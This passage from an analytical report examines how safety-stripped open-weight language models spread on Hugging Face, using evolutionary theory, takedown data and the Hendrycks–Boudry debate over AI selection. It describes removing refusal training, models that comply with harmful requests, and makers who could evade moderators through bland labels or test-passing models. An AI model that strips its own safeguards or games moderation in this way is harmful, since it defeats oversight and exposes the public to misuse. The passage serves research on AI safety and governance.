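The second and third rows end with almost the same share of stripped models, so the share alone isn't enough to tell which process produced it. In the second row, stripped models have more derivatives than ordinary ones, and almost nobody strips an ordinary model. In the third, stripping doesn't affect how many derivatives a model has, and all the growth comes from people removing safety training from more ordinary models.

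In the last row, stripped models have half as many derivatives as ordinary ones, yet their share stays at 2%. It would stay there if the rates did not change, because fresh removal of safety training would offset selection against stripped models. Biologists call this mutation-selection balance. The share of stripped models can therefore hold steady even when adopters strongly avoid them.

Nettle showed the same problem with simulated singers. Each simulation ran for 20 generations of 1,000 singers, and each new singer learned from five in the previous generation. In one simulation, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but forgot some of the details, which made the songs simpler. In a third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler. The three graphs of average complexity looked almost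 identical.

Selection and fresh removal contributed equally in the first row only because of the numbers chosen. Selection contributes more once the stripped share exceeds the rate of fresh removal divided by the selection coefficient *s*. Here the rate of fresh removal is 1%, and *s* is 0.5 because stripped models leave three derivatives for every two that ordinary models leave, so the threshold is 2%. If nothing else changes, the share after another generation is 6.74%, with 1.86 points of the increase from selection and 0.94 from fresh removal.

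On Hugging Face, stripped models are about 0.4% of repositories, and fresh removals are about 0.4% of new ones. By the same formula, these rough figures imply that stripped models would have to leave at least twice as many derivatives as ordinary models before selection contributed more than fresh removal. Both percentages are too low for language models alone, but for the same reason, so their ratio may be more reliable than either. The ratio is still an estimate from two totals that nobody collected for this purpose.

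### What nobody has measured

The main gap in the data is how many derivatives stripped models leave compared with ordinary ones. The average of 2.4 repackaged copies has no baseline from ordinary models. Even with one, a better value of *w* would count the derivatives that go on to have derivatives of their own.

No one has measured the rate of fresh removal among ordinary language models either. 10a Labs counted the removals but not the other derivatives that people made from the same parents. It also didn't check how many originals came from a parent that somebody had already stripped, which would make them cases of inheritance rather than fresh removal.

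The example assumes that every derivative of a stripped model is also stripped, which is probably not true. Merging can dilute the effect of the stripping, and a company could train a stripped model to refuse again. No study has counted these reversals. They would make the transmission term smaller, and could make it negative once stripped models were common.

Treating the trait as yes-or-no also hides partial changes, but the equation works equally well with the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers. The merge that answered 32 of 55 requests (58.2%) had parents that averaged 66.4%, so Δ*z* was −8.2 points. Lin and colleagues' table gives comparable averages for each method, but only for derivatives already labelled uncensored, so using them for all derivatives would greatly overstate how often refusals disappear.

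In *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems*, Ren and He (2023) applied the equation to 910 Wikipedia articles about aquarium fish over 163 weeks. They kept only the selection term, partly because digital copying is so accurate. That would be a mistake for AI models because, although the files copy perfectly, people deliberately alter many of them before publishing the next version.

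*Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, a study of online communities, keeps both terms and calls everything outside selection "stochastic", or random. That label would also be wrong for stripped models, since much of what falls outside selection is intentional.

New base models have no parents, so the standard equation, which requires every descendant to have an ancestor, cannot include them. In the first example, adding 2,000 ordinary base models to the new generation would reduce the stripped share from 3.94% to 3.59%, although no adopter had changed their behaviour. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* describes extended versions of the equation with terms for newcomers, which biologists need for migrants.

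Applying any version to Hugging Face would require knowing which model each derivative came from, but the records uploaders supply are incomplete and nobody verifies them. In September 2024, for instance, a developer advertised a model as a breakthrough fine-tune until others compared its weights with those of existing models and found the claims did not hold up. *modelDNA* lists at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 showing that traces of ancestry remain in a model after changes such as fine-tuning, merging and compression. Researchers could use these traces to identify many of the missing parents from the model files.

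## What platforms take down, and what survives

A model's share of the population depends on how many copies people make and how many they delete. Hosting platforms delete most of the public copies that get removed, so takedowns are the main check on the spread of safety-stripped models. How much takedowns slow that spread depends on what a platform forbids, how hard it searches for violations, and how many copies other people already have when it acts.

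### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's rules on cyberattacks are about a model's purpose. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms, quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The policy also bans content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. A stripped model will probably write malicious code if asked, but it will also write a horror story, and its weights don't show which use its maker intended.

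Researchers and journalists read the policy differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* treats uploading an uncensored model as a violation in itself. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, focuses on where the platform draws the line between an unrestricted tool and one intended for attacks. Hugging Face can draw that line almost anywhere, because another clause in the ConductAtlas archive lets it moderate content outside the listed categories case by case.

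The policy is dated April 10, 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records no change between its first capture in May 2026 and its latest on October 21. In the meantime, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the platform for $12.9 billion (Cirrone, 2026, *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*). The sale has not closed. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) gave a target of the first half of 2027 and said the platform would stay independent and not favour Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia's chief executive has also promised to keep it open across models and computing platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). These are mostly promises to competitors and customers, and they don't settle what Nvidia would delete.

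### How it enforces the rules

Enforcement usually starts with a complaint. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a user who reports a repository gives a reason, and that the report opens a public discussion on the model's page. Instead of deleting the model, the company can then make it less visible in its lists, ask the maker to make it private, or gate it, so that users must accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) says the company prefers to let users and makers settle conflicts, "intervening only when necessary".

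It is unclear how much Hugging Face looks for violations itself. When Transformer asked in 2025 about tools for making fake pornography of celebrities, a spokesperson said staff were always working to identify such content and invited the reporter to send examples, but did not answer a question about proactive searches (Transformer, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). A year later, a European watchdog found that seven of the nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when given a plain request (Stan, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, 2026). The French commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and to French authorities (Loupia, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, 2026).

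The "Not For All Audiences" label on Hugging Face is a content warning, so it doesn't measure enforcement against stripped models. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes it as a tag that can go in a repository's description to spare people violent or sexual content they didn't ask for. Lin and colleagues found the label on 1,916 of their 11,598 models (16.52%) and took it as a sign that Hugging Face had identified a violation, but a maker who adds it is warning readers. The label is also an incomplete guide to adult content, since nearly twice as many models in the same census advertise adult role-play.

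Stokel-Walker's article gives a better idea of how rarely the platform acts. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October it took down one, a stripped version of a strong Chinese model that the version's maker had labelled for offensive cyber operations. Another stripped version of the same model, by the same maker, stayed up behind a gate, and the maker says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that other accounts advertised for attacks also stayed up. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed that one and not the others.

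The deleted and surviving repositories visibly differed in their labels, but the two versions probably had much the same capabilities. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, which Stokel-Walker cites, the original Chinese model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

Hugging Face acts much faster against malware than against stripped models. In November 2026 it disabled 13 repositories from one campaign on the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Anyone can check a file for malicious code, whereas a stripped model does harm only through what somebody asks of it. But acting quickly doesn't guarantee that a platform removes every copy. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*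 (2026) describes five infected models, two of them advertised as uncensored, that people downloaded 2,428 times before the platform disabled them. One copy was still available from a separate registry when the article came out.

### The account that disappeared

The second-largest repackager in the 10a Labs census is no longer on Hugging Face, and neither are its 936 copies of stripped models. 10a Labs noticed this after collecting its data and doesn't say whether the platform or the owner removed them. It presents the case as evidence that takedowns don't reduce supply, because the 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem".

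However, it reports no search for them, and the example doesn't fit well with the argument that deleting an original leaves its copies in place. Here the copies themselves disappeared, 11% of all those in the census. Any that survive do so because someone else had already copied the files and republished them.

Two other sources allow a rough guess at how many of the 936 models survived elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five other platforms, which would be about 310 of the 936. The closest case of an actual purge involves image generators. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that another platform deleted at least 50,000 models in 2025 that imitated real people, and that a reporter with a list of them found about 5,000 on Hugging Face. At that rate, about 90 of the 936 would have reappeared.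 The guess could be much too high or much too low. The first figure counts copies that existed before any takedown, and some mirrors may delete a model when its source disappears. The second covers only one destination and a different kind of model.

Anyone with the list of 936 could easily check this directly. Wang and Buyya found that different publishers' compressed files are almost never identical, so an identical file elsewhere would almost certainly be a copy of the deleted one. A different file of the same model would be someone else's conversion.

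The second kind of survival may matter more. If the uncompressed original is still up, any repackager can convert it again with some computing time, and users may never notice that the first version is gone. Deleting a file therefore doesn't necessarily make the model unavailable, and nobody has measured either outcome for this report.

### Copies on other platforms

Smaller platforms mirror models from Hugging Face to fill out their catalogues. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models in their study on the five platforms they searched, nearly two-thirds on OpenCSG and most of the rest on ModelScope. The counts for the five platforms add up to 4,305, so at most 479 models were on more than one. Most of the others had a single public backup.

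After the researchers contacted the platforms, OpenCSG and one other promised to improve their services. If OpenCSG deleted every model on the list, the share with a copy on the remaining four platforms would fall from 33% to between 12% and 16%. Copies on other platforms are therefore a less robust backup than "a third have spread" suggests. Private copies would be unaffected, and there may be many, since every download creates one.

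### Licences

Some developers' terms forbid removing safeguards. Meta's acceptable use policy for recent Llama models, for example, bars people from intentionally removing safety measures. A developer who thinks a derivative breaches its licence could send Hugging Face a copyright takedown notice. If the uploader contests it, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' copy of Hugging Face's policy.

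Even determined enforcement of licence terms would miss most stripped models. 10a Labs traces 57% of the repositories it classified to Western base models, and among those it could identify, 52% come from Llama and 17% from Google's Gemma. Llama and Gemma therefore account for about two-fifths of all stripped models, and some of those come from versions with older or looser terms. Many Qwen models have a standard licence without such restrictions. Makers of derivatives also often replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one, so the next person to copy the model may not know about the restriction.

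Neither 10a Labs nor Lin and colleagues describe a developer enforcing a ban on removing safety training. The web applications that Lin and colleagues counted as breaches had broken limits on commercial use. If developers don't pursue companies that charge customers for a restricted model, they seem unlikely to pursue hobbyists who give one away.

### What each kind of takedown would reach

10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply, because a few accounts make most of the copies. Action against repackagers would affect more files than action against producers, but it would also affect more people who have nothing to do with stripped models.

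| Target | What would go | What would remain | Other people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The producer whose models others copied most | 192 originals | About 1,800 copies under other accounts | Researchers who need uncompressed versions |
| The third-largest repackager | 364 copies | The originals | Users of more than 25,000 other conversions |
| A registry's default family of stripped models | Easy installation for new users of up to 499 applications | Copies on users' machines and on Hugging Face | Users of ordinary chatbots and document tools built on that family |
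| Applications classed as malicious | 411 public projects | The models, and any private code | Few, if the classification is right |

A platform could avoid most of the collateral damage in the second row by deleting individual repositories instead of whole accounts, but it would then have to decide which repositories to delete. About three in ten of the 10a Labs search results were false positives, so deleting every repository with a suspicious word in its description would remove thousands of harmless models.

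When a platform deletes a producer's originals, it could remove more models by also looking for their descendants. *modelDNA* surveys the traces of ancestry that survive compression and merging. These traces might let the platform find the 1,800 copies by examining their files, whatever their publishers call them. Nobody appears to have tried this for takedowns.

Intent is easiest to see in applications, because a project's instructions usually state what it is for. GitHub allows code that both security researchers and criminals could use, and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. It bans projects designed to make sexual images of children, terrorist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent, and judges what a project is designed for by how it is configured and marketed. Acting against applications has limited reach, because a fraudster can run the same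 model with code that never goes on GitHub.

### Would takedowns breed resistance?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that imperfect containment of AI favors systems that evade it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Their claim is part of a wider dispute over whether AI systems could evolve out of human control, but takedowns offer a way to test it.

An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria in a population. Some survivors carry a protective gene and pass it on, so the next generation is harder to kill. This kind of selection requires a heritable difference that affects survival. A stripped model's survival on Hugging Face has so far depended on its repository's name and description, because reports and searches rely on those. The weights have almost no effect on whether a moderator notices the model. If two models had identical weights, but one was advertised for hacking and the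 other had a dull name, only the first would be at much risk of removal.

So any adaptation to takedowns would have to be in the labels, which people write. The October case fits, because the version that openly advertised attacks was removed while a related version with a less explicit label stayed up. But it is only one case, and there is no sign that the maker had changed anything in response to takedowns. A study could compare what known producers write before and after a large purge, and test whether their models still answer harmful requests. If the descriptions became blander while the models stayed equally compliant, that would be evidence of evasion.

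A maker who evades moderators by dropping the words they search for would lose users and copies, because people looking for a stripped model search for the same words, and at least one large repackager chose models by them. Biologists often find a similar disadvantage in bacteria, where resistance can slow growth when no antibiotic is present. Deleting only openly labelled models might therefore slow the spread of stripped models even if every maker learned to avoid deletion. It would also make stripped models harder to count, because the censuses depend on the same words.

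People can also move a model without altering it, as someone did by re-uploading the 5,000 image generators, or prepare for takedowns in advance. Volunteers already archive models, mostly stripped ones, away from the hosting platforms, although all the originals were still up on December 1, 2026, according to a Korean developer forum. No takedown had selected for this behaviour, and the volunteers were acting because they expected one, which bacteria cannot do.

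The comparison with antibiotics would fit better if platforms began testing how models behave. A model's weights would then affect whether it stayed on the platform, and makers would have a reason to publish models that do well on the test but still comply with harmful requests elsewhere. Even then, someone would have to build or select such a model, so the resistance would come from people's choices and last only as long as they maintained it.

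### The case for leaving them up

The developer of the automated stripping tool told Stokel-Walker that it only turns a model into "an answering machine". According to a Taiwanese summary of the article, 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, the developer also claims that most demand comes from legitimate research. That is hard to reconcile with the role-play that makers advertise, unless research is defined very broadly. But the same summary reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about these models but accepts that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

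When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company needed an open model for its investigation and used a Chinese open-weight one (Stan, *Hugging Face CEO*, 2026). This case supports publishing weights in general more than publishing safety-stripped versions, because an ordinary open-weight model may be lenient enough for such work, as DeepSeek R1 was for most of the soldiers' questions.

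A stronger argument for leaving stripped models up is that deleting them hinders harmless users most. Anyone with a laptop and some patience can strip a model, so deletion delays a determined criminal by an afternoon, while a nurse or novelist who only wanted fewer refusals may give up. Woodward answers that what a determined criminal can do alone differs from what a platform gives everyone. The disagreement depends on how many people would misuse a stripped model but not bother to make one, which no study has estimated. The 10a Labs collection has three ambiguous applications for every explicitly malicious one, which gives some idea of who else would lose access.

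Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, and points out that makers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusals can be removed, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He wants research into ways of customising models that leave some safeguards in place.

Hugging Face already has two tools that could make casual copying of stripped models less likely while keeping them available to researchers. It can lower a model's ranking, which ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) lists among the penalties in the site's policy, and a model's maker can use a gate to ask who wants the files. But a gate covers only one repository, so once an approved user publishes a compressed copy elsewhere on the site, everyone else can download that copy without asking.

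## Breeding or natural selection

A stripped model is copied only when a person decides to copy it, so the people who share these models are somewhat like breeders of dogs or wheat. But nobody decides how many stripped models there should be or which should be the most common. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether selection like this counts as breeding. Their arguments are mostly about AI in general and about the future, but they can be tried out on stripped models, which already exist.

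### Methodical and unconscious selection

Charles Darwin distinguished two ways in which people change domestic animals and plants. In methodical selection, a breeder tries to change a breed to match a standard chosen in advance. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value most and destroy the others without any thought of altering the breed, but it slowly changes anyway. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin gives the example of a man who keeps pointers. The man gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those, but neither wishes nor expects to change the breed permanently. Darwin thought unconscious selection mattered more for his argument than the work of eminent breeders. In *Selection by Man*, a chapter from a later work on domestication, he added that the two kinds blend into each other and that only extreme cases are clearly separate.

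Most people who spread stripped models are like the pointer owner. Someone who downloads one for role-play wants a good role-play partner and gives no thought to what other people's models are like. Even the repackager who picked models by words associated with stripping may have only wanted to fill an account. The company that commissioned a stripped Mistral model was closer to a methodical breeder, because it knew what it wanted before the model existed. The third-largest repackager converted models of every kind, so it was hardly selecting for stripping.

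Darwin wrote that people do not try to cause variation, though they do so by accident when they cross breeds or move them to new conditions. People who strip models cause it on purpose, and their work afterwards is also easier. Most new traits in animals are faint at first and weakly inherited, so a breeder needs years of patience and a very good eye. But when a trait is conspicuous and firmly inherited, according to Darwin, the breeder only has to preserve the animals that have it and keep them from crossing with others. The absence of refusals is such a trait. Anyone can notice it within minutes, and compression barely affects it, though merging with an ordinary model can dilute it. It can spread even if the people choosing the models have no skill.

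### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection will shape AI even though people build it. He expects AI agents, meaning programs that pursue tasks with little supervision, to meet Lewontin's conditions because they will differ from one another, developers will base new ones on old ones, and some will spread more than others. Traits can pass between generations even if nobody copies a file, as when a company imitates a rival's successful agent.

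Hendrycks next argues that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an individual's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by another male, because the mother will then mate again sooner. A gene that made males spare these cubs would not last long, since its carriers would father fewer cubs of their own.

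Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to have the same effect on AI agents. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the two agents will behave alike most of the time. But when breaking the law would be profitable and nobody would notice, the second agent does better, so agents like it spread. A developer who builds only well-behaved agents can't prevent this, because someone else will build a less scrupulous one that outcompetes them.

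Stripped models are a simple, existing example of weakened constraints. If Hendrycks is right, they should spread wherever refusals put somebody at a disadvantage. That was the case with EdgeRunner AI's military model, which answered almost none of the veterans' questions until the company's researchers stripped it.

In an appendix, Hendrycks explains why the main argument ignores the difference between artificial and natural selection. He argues that people nominally in control tend to choose whatever keeps them competitive, which may not be what they would ideally choose. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Robert Brandon, cited in *The causes of COVID-19*, likewise calls artificial selection "just one type of natural selection".

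Hendrycks's reasoning fits companies better than it fits the people behind most stripped models. Most producers published only one stripped model, and the operator of the largest repackaging account described the work as essentially a free service. No competitor forces a hobbyist to prefer a model that doesn't refuse. Role-play sites that charge a monthly fee face more of this competitive pressure.

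The appendix also gives a stricter version of the conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A trait evolves by natural selection if individuals vary in it, if it partly explains why some leave more offspring than others, and if offspring inherit it without a built-in tendency to change in one direction. Stripped models meet the first condition, but it isn't clear that they meet the other two. Nobody has shown that stripping itself leads people to make more copies of a model, and people who strip ordinary models keep changing the derivatives in one direction. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so natural selection may still be happening, but one can't infer it from them.

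### Degrees of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI models may meet Lewontin's minimal conditions, but they think Hendrycks's argument switches between two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions apply whether or not anybody does the selecting, so they cover dogs as well as wolves. The evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from the wild, where nobody does the selecting. In many dog breeds, people killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, so meekness and obedience raised a dog's fitness. Breeders of pit bulls and other fighting dogs selected for aggression instead.

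Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces" to compare such cases. A space has several dimensions, and a population's position on each one shows how closely it resembles a textbook case of natural selection. Most computer viruses, for example, reproduce at different rates but have no source of variation, so they are marginal cases. Several of the dimensions apply to stripped models.

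| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | Stripped models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Downloads are exact, and compression changes the weights slightly |
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination, without foresight | Mostly deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Large when people strip a model, smaller when they compress one |
| Ancestry | Few parents, separate branches | Usually one parent, but merges have several, and scripts and datasets pass between families |
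| Specialised reproduction | Egg and sperm cells found the next generation, and other body cells don't | Uncompressed models have derivatives, and compressed copies rarely do |
| Reason for success | The individual's own features | Partly the model, partly its publisher, its description and registry defaults |
| Who selects | Nobody | People, one copy at a time |

Stripped models are close to the textbook case in how accurately people copy them and how few of them start new lines, but far from it in where the changes come from. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the last row, arguing that even if all variation were random, intelligent selectors would change what gets selected. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also separates selection from the source of variation. In its model, people control fitness by deciding which AI systems get computing power,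 while the systems determine what their successors are like. With stripped models, people control both fitness and what the successors are like.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated to the extent that people decide which of its members reproduce, and feral when it regains control of its own reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since many roam unsupervised and most choose their own mates. The definition doesn't depend on temperament, so if an army kept choosing the most lethal AI system it could build, the result would be dangerous but domesticated. A stripped model made for hacking is domesticated in the same sense.

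They also doubt that competition necessarily makes a technology less safe. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because passengers cared about safety. The airline comparison works less well for stripped models. An unsafe airline endangers its own customers, who can choose another one. When someone uses a stripped model for fraud, the victim bears the harm and has no say in which models people copy.

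### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper in *PNAS* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draws a distinction similar to the one between domestication and ferality. In its breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In its ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment without human control. One of its examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved there, though nobody had designed them.

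They are less reassured by the breeder scenario than Boudry and Friederich are. People select animals and crops for things like fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect how easy they are to control, whereas people will select AI for cognitive ability, which does. Selection also continues after the developer has finished its own. A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for whatever keeps users engaged, and attackers for offensive capability. Stripping is a clear example, because the developer trains a model to refuse and somebody downstream prefers it without the refusals.

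Müller and colleagues say much the same about open weights. The models are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions do well. "This looks less like husbandry and more like ecology," they write, in a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*.

Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without a central programme, through countless decisions, many of them unconscious in Darwin's sense. Bad intentions do not change this, because people who select AI for attacks or for its hold on users are still breeding it for traits they want, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. Boudry argues that greater ability does not by itself make a system harder to control, since chess programs now far outplay any grandmaster and are no more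 difficult to manage than before. Having a variety of breeders should also make it less likely that all AI evolves towards one type, just as dog breeders produced many kinds of dog.

The two sides also disagree about how to classify a borderline case, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This research system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry considers it ordinary breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have descendants. By that standard, stripped models are harder to classify than the research system. Each adopter tests for something, even if only whether the model will write a horror story, but no one chose the combined test that decides which models become common.

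In July 2026 *PNAS* published a condensed version of Boudry's argument as a letter. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but called the original paper's assessment of how close it is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that uncertainty is no reason to postpone action when the possible harm includes the collapse of human society. They also argued that breeding can go wrong even under full human control, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

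In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that judging AI by its behaviour carries risks but points out that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. On precaution, Boudry objects that holding a technology back also does harm, citing countries that suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots although the disease caused far more of them.

The history of breeding also gives some support to Müller and colleagues. Boudry and Friederich mention that breeders sometimes reactivated a dormant gene without knowing it and produced poisonous potatoes. A similar but milder thing has happened with the stripped Qwen model that had about 216,000 downloads. Its users can see at once that it rarely refuses, but few will notice that it does worse than the original model on questions that people commonly get wrong. Presumably nobody wanted that change, but everyone who copies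 the model passes it on.

Both sides agree that the answer would change if models copied themselves without a person deciding they should, and Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems have already done this.

### Who controls a stripped model's reproduction

According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of Boudry's essay, everything depends on selection pressures and who controls reproduction. People control the making of each copy of a stripped model, but no one controls the population.

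The earlier paper and Boudry's later essay give different tests for whether stripped models are domesticated. Boudry and Friederich write that for AI to remain domesticated, people must control its reproduction and follow some overarching plan in deciding which systems to copy and which to discard. People who copy stripped models have no such plan, but neither did the medieval farmers whom Boudry counts as breeders in the essay. Stripped models are therefore domesticated by the essay's test but not by the paper's. Even by the paper's test they have not gone feral, because other people took over when the original developer lost control.

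Control over reproduction normally includes the power to prevent it, and the comparison with dogs is weakest on this point. A breeder owns the dogs, can keep a vicious one from mating, and has to feed every animal that lives. Someone who regrets publishing a stripped model can delete only their own copy. Storing a model costs almost nothing, so an unpopular one can sit on a server for years and then become popular again, whereas a neglected breed dies out. Darwin's unconscious selection involved destroying the less valued individuals as well as preserving the best. People preserve many stripped models but, apart from takedowns, destroy few.

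Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under absolute, centralised human control, according to an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary. This remedy comes too late for existing open-weight models, because no developer has that kind of control over weights it has already published.

In another letter to *PNAS*, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless they have something to measure. They suggest checking AI systems for at least five properties.

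| Property | Do stripped models have it? |
|---|---|
| Creating copies autonomously | No, though some people have automated the conversion work |
| Passing on changes | Yes, through the weights |
| A source of variation | Yes, mainly fine-tuning, editing and merging |
| Selection pressure | Yes, from users, repackagers and, to a small extent, takedowns |
| Access to its surroundings, such as a browser or cloud computing | Only if an application provides it |

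Stripped models clearly have three of the five. Rana and Singh had agents in mind and don't propose a passing score, but the first row matters most to the dispute because it separates a population that people copy from one that copies itself. Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep ancestry records that include merges and adapters. Hugging Face's records are incomplete and fall far short of that standard.

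People who choose stripped models are selecting for the loss of a restraint, whereas breeders usually want tamer animals. But a refusal means that a model hasn't done what its user asked, so a stripped model is more obedient to its user and less obedient to the company that trained it. Such a model is quite different from an AI that pursues its own survival. It could still be "selfish" in Hendrycks's broad sense, which requires no intention, if the loss of refusals helped it to spread at other people's expense.

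Boudry and Friederich think that describing a trait as selfish adds little when people do the selecting. Breeders' taste for cute puppies already explains cocker spaniels, without describing the dogs' genes as manipulating breeders. Likewise, people's impatience with refusals is enough to explain the spread of stripped models, without describing the models as exploiting it. The selfish description would be more useful if a trait spread that adopters neither wanted nor knew about.

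### What each side would predict

If Hendrycks is right, models with fewer restraints should make up a growing share of those in use as competition intensifies, even if most people would prefer otherwise. There is little sign of this yet. Stripped models are still a small share of the models on Hugging Face, and OpenRouter, where companies compete for paying customers, offered hardly any in October 2025. But this is weak evidence against the prediction, because Hendrycks was writing about future agents that make business decisions with little oversight, while many people use stripped models only for conversation.

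On Boudry's account, the population should follow its breeders' wishes. Stripped versions of parent models that refuse often should therefore be copied more than stripped versions of those that refuse less. Demand for stripping should also fall if developers make their models refuse less. Researchers could check the first prediction by measuring how often each open-weight parent refuses and comparing that with the number of copies its stripped versions have. The comparison would mean little unless the parents were similar in size and fame. If competition for fewer restraints were the main force, as Hendrycks expects, greater leniency would not end the demand, and makers would keep removing the remaining limits.

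The two accounts also differ on whether many independent choices push models in one direction. People advertise stripped models for role-play, coding, security work and medicine, and this variety gives some support to Boudry's view that many breeders produce many breeds. Most of the licence changes that Laufer and colleagues measured went in the same direction, although many people had chosen separately, which is evidence for the other view. People with very different purposes can dislike the same licence term, and the same may be true of refusals.

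Müller and colleagues would expect selection by many users and platforms to bring out traits that no developer intended, such as skill at keeping people engaged. Researchers could look for this by comparing several stripped versions of the same role-play model and testing whether the widely copied ones flatter users more, or are less likely to end a conversation, than the rarely copied ones. If so, and if their makers never advertised these traits, unconscious selection would be changing these models as owners of pointers changed that breed. Boudry could still call that breeding, but knowing what adopters wanted would no longer be enough to predict what they got.

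## How far the comparison with cancer holds

People who adopt a stripped model do the copying, whereas a tumour cell copies itself, so the two populations grow differently. Every new tumour cell can produce more cells, so a clone with a constant advantage grows by the same percentage in each period. A new copy of a stripped model adds little to the rate of copying, because it usually stays on one person's computer and people who want to build on the model go back to the uncompressed original. The number of new copies depends mainly on how many people want one and how easily they can make it.

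The number of stripped models can grow rapidly just because more people take up stripping each month, so rapid growth alone doesn't show that the models multiply as tumour cells do. After an automated tool came out in November 2025, people stripped nearly four times as many models a month as before, and the increase had little to do with how many stripped models already existed. Popularity does compound to some extent, because lists sorted by downloads help people find the models that others have already chosen.

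### Competition and displacement

Tumour cells compete for space, oxygen and nutrients, which is why Nowell expected each fitter variant to displace the one before it. Downloading a stripped version of Qwen leaves the original files available to anyone. Lewontin argued that selection doesn't require scarcity, and on that view stripped models could become a larger share of all models even if ordinary models lost no users.

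Memory and people's attention are scarce, though, so stripped models compete for use much more than for storage. 10a Labs found that 41% of the entries in its census have between three and eight billion weights, the range that laptops and consumer graphics cards handle most easily. A 500-gigabyte disk could store more than a hundred compressed models of that size, but a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can load only two or three at once, and its owner probably uses only one. Few people look past the first page of search results, and a tutorial usually recommends one model.

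If stripped versions displaced their parents as a fitter clone does, the parents' downloads should fall when stripped versions appear. Nobody seems to have checked, but downloads of the best-known stripped Qwen model give a rough limit on the loss from a single version. It had at most about 8% as many downloads as its parent, so even if everyone who chose it would otherwise have downloaded the parent, the parent lost at most about 7% of the downloads it would have had. Other stripped versions of the same parent would add to the loss. Stripped versions probably displace one another more than they displace their parents, because someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse rarely needs several, but no study has followed their shares over time.

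No single stripped model has taken over the population either. The most popular family among developers is used in 30% of the applications on GitHub, and it includes models built on several parents. Many tumours also contain several branches that hold each other back, which weakens this evidence against the comparison.

Ancestry shows a clearer difference, because a tumour usually descends from one altered cell, while more than a thousand producers have stripped models separately.

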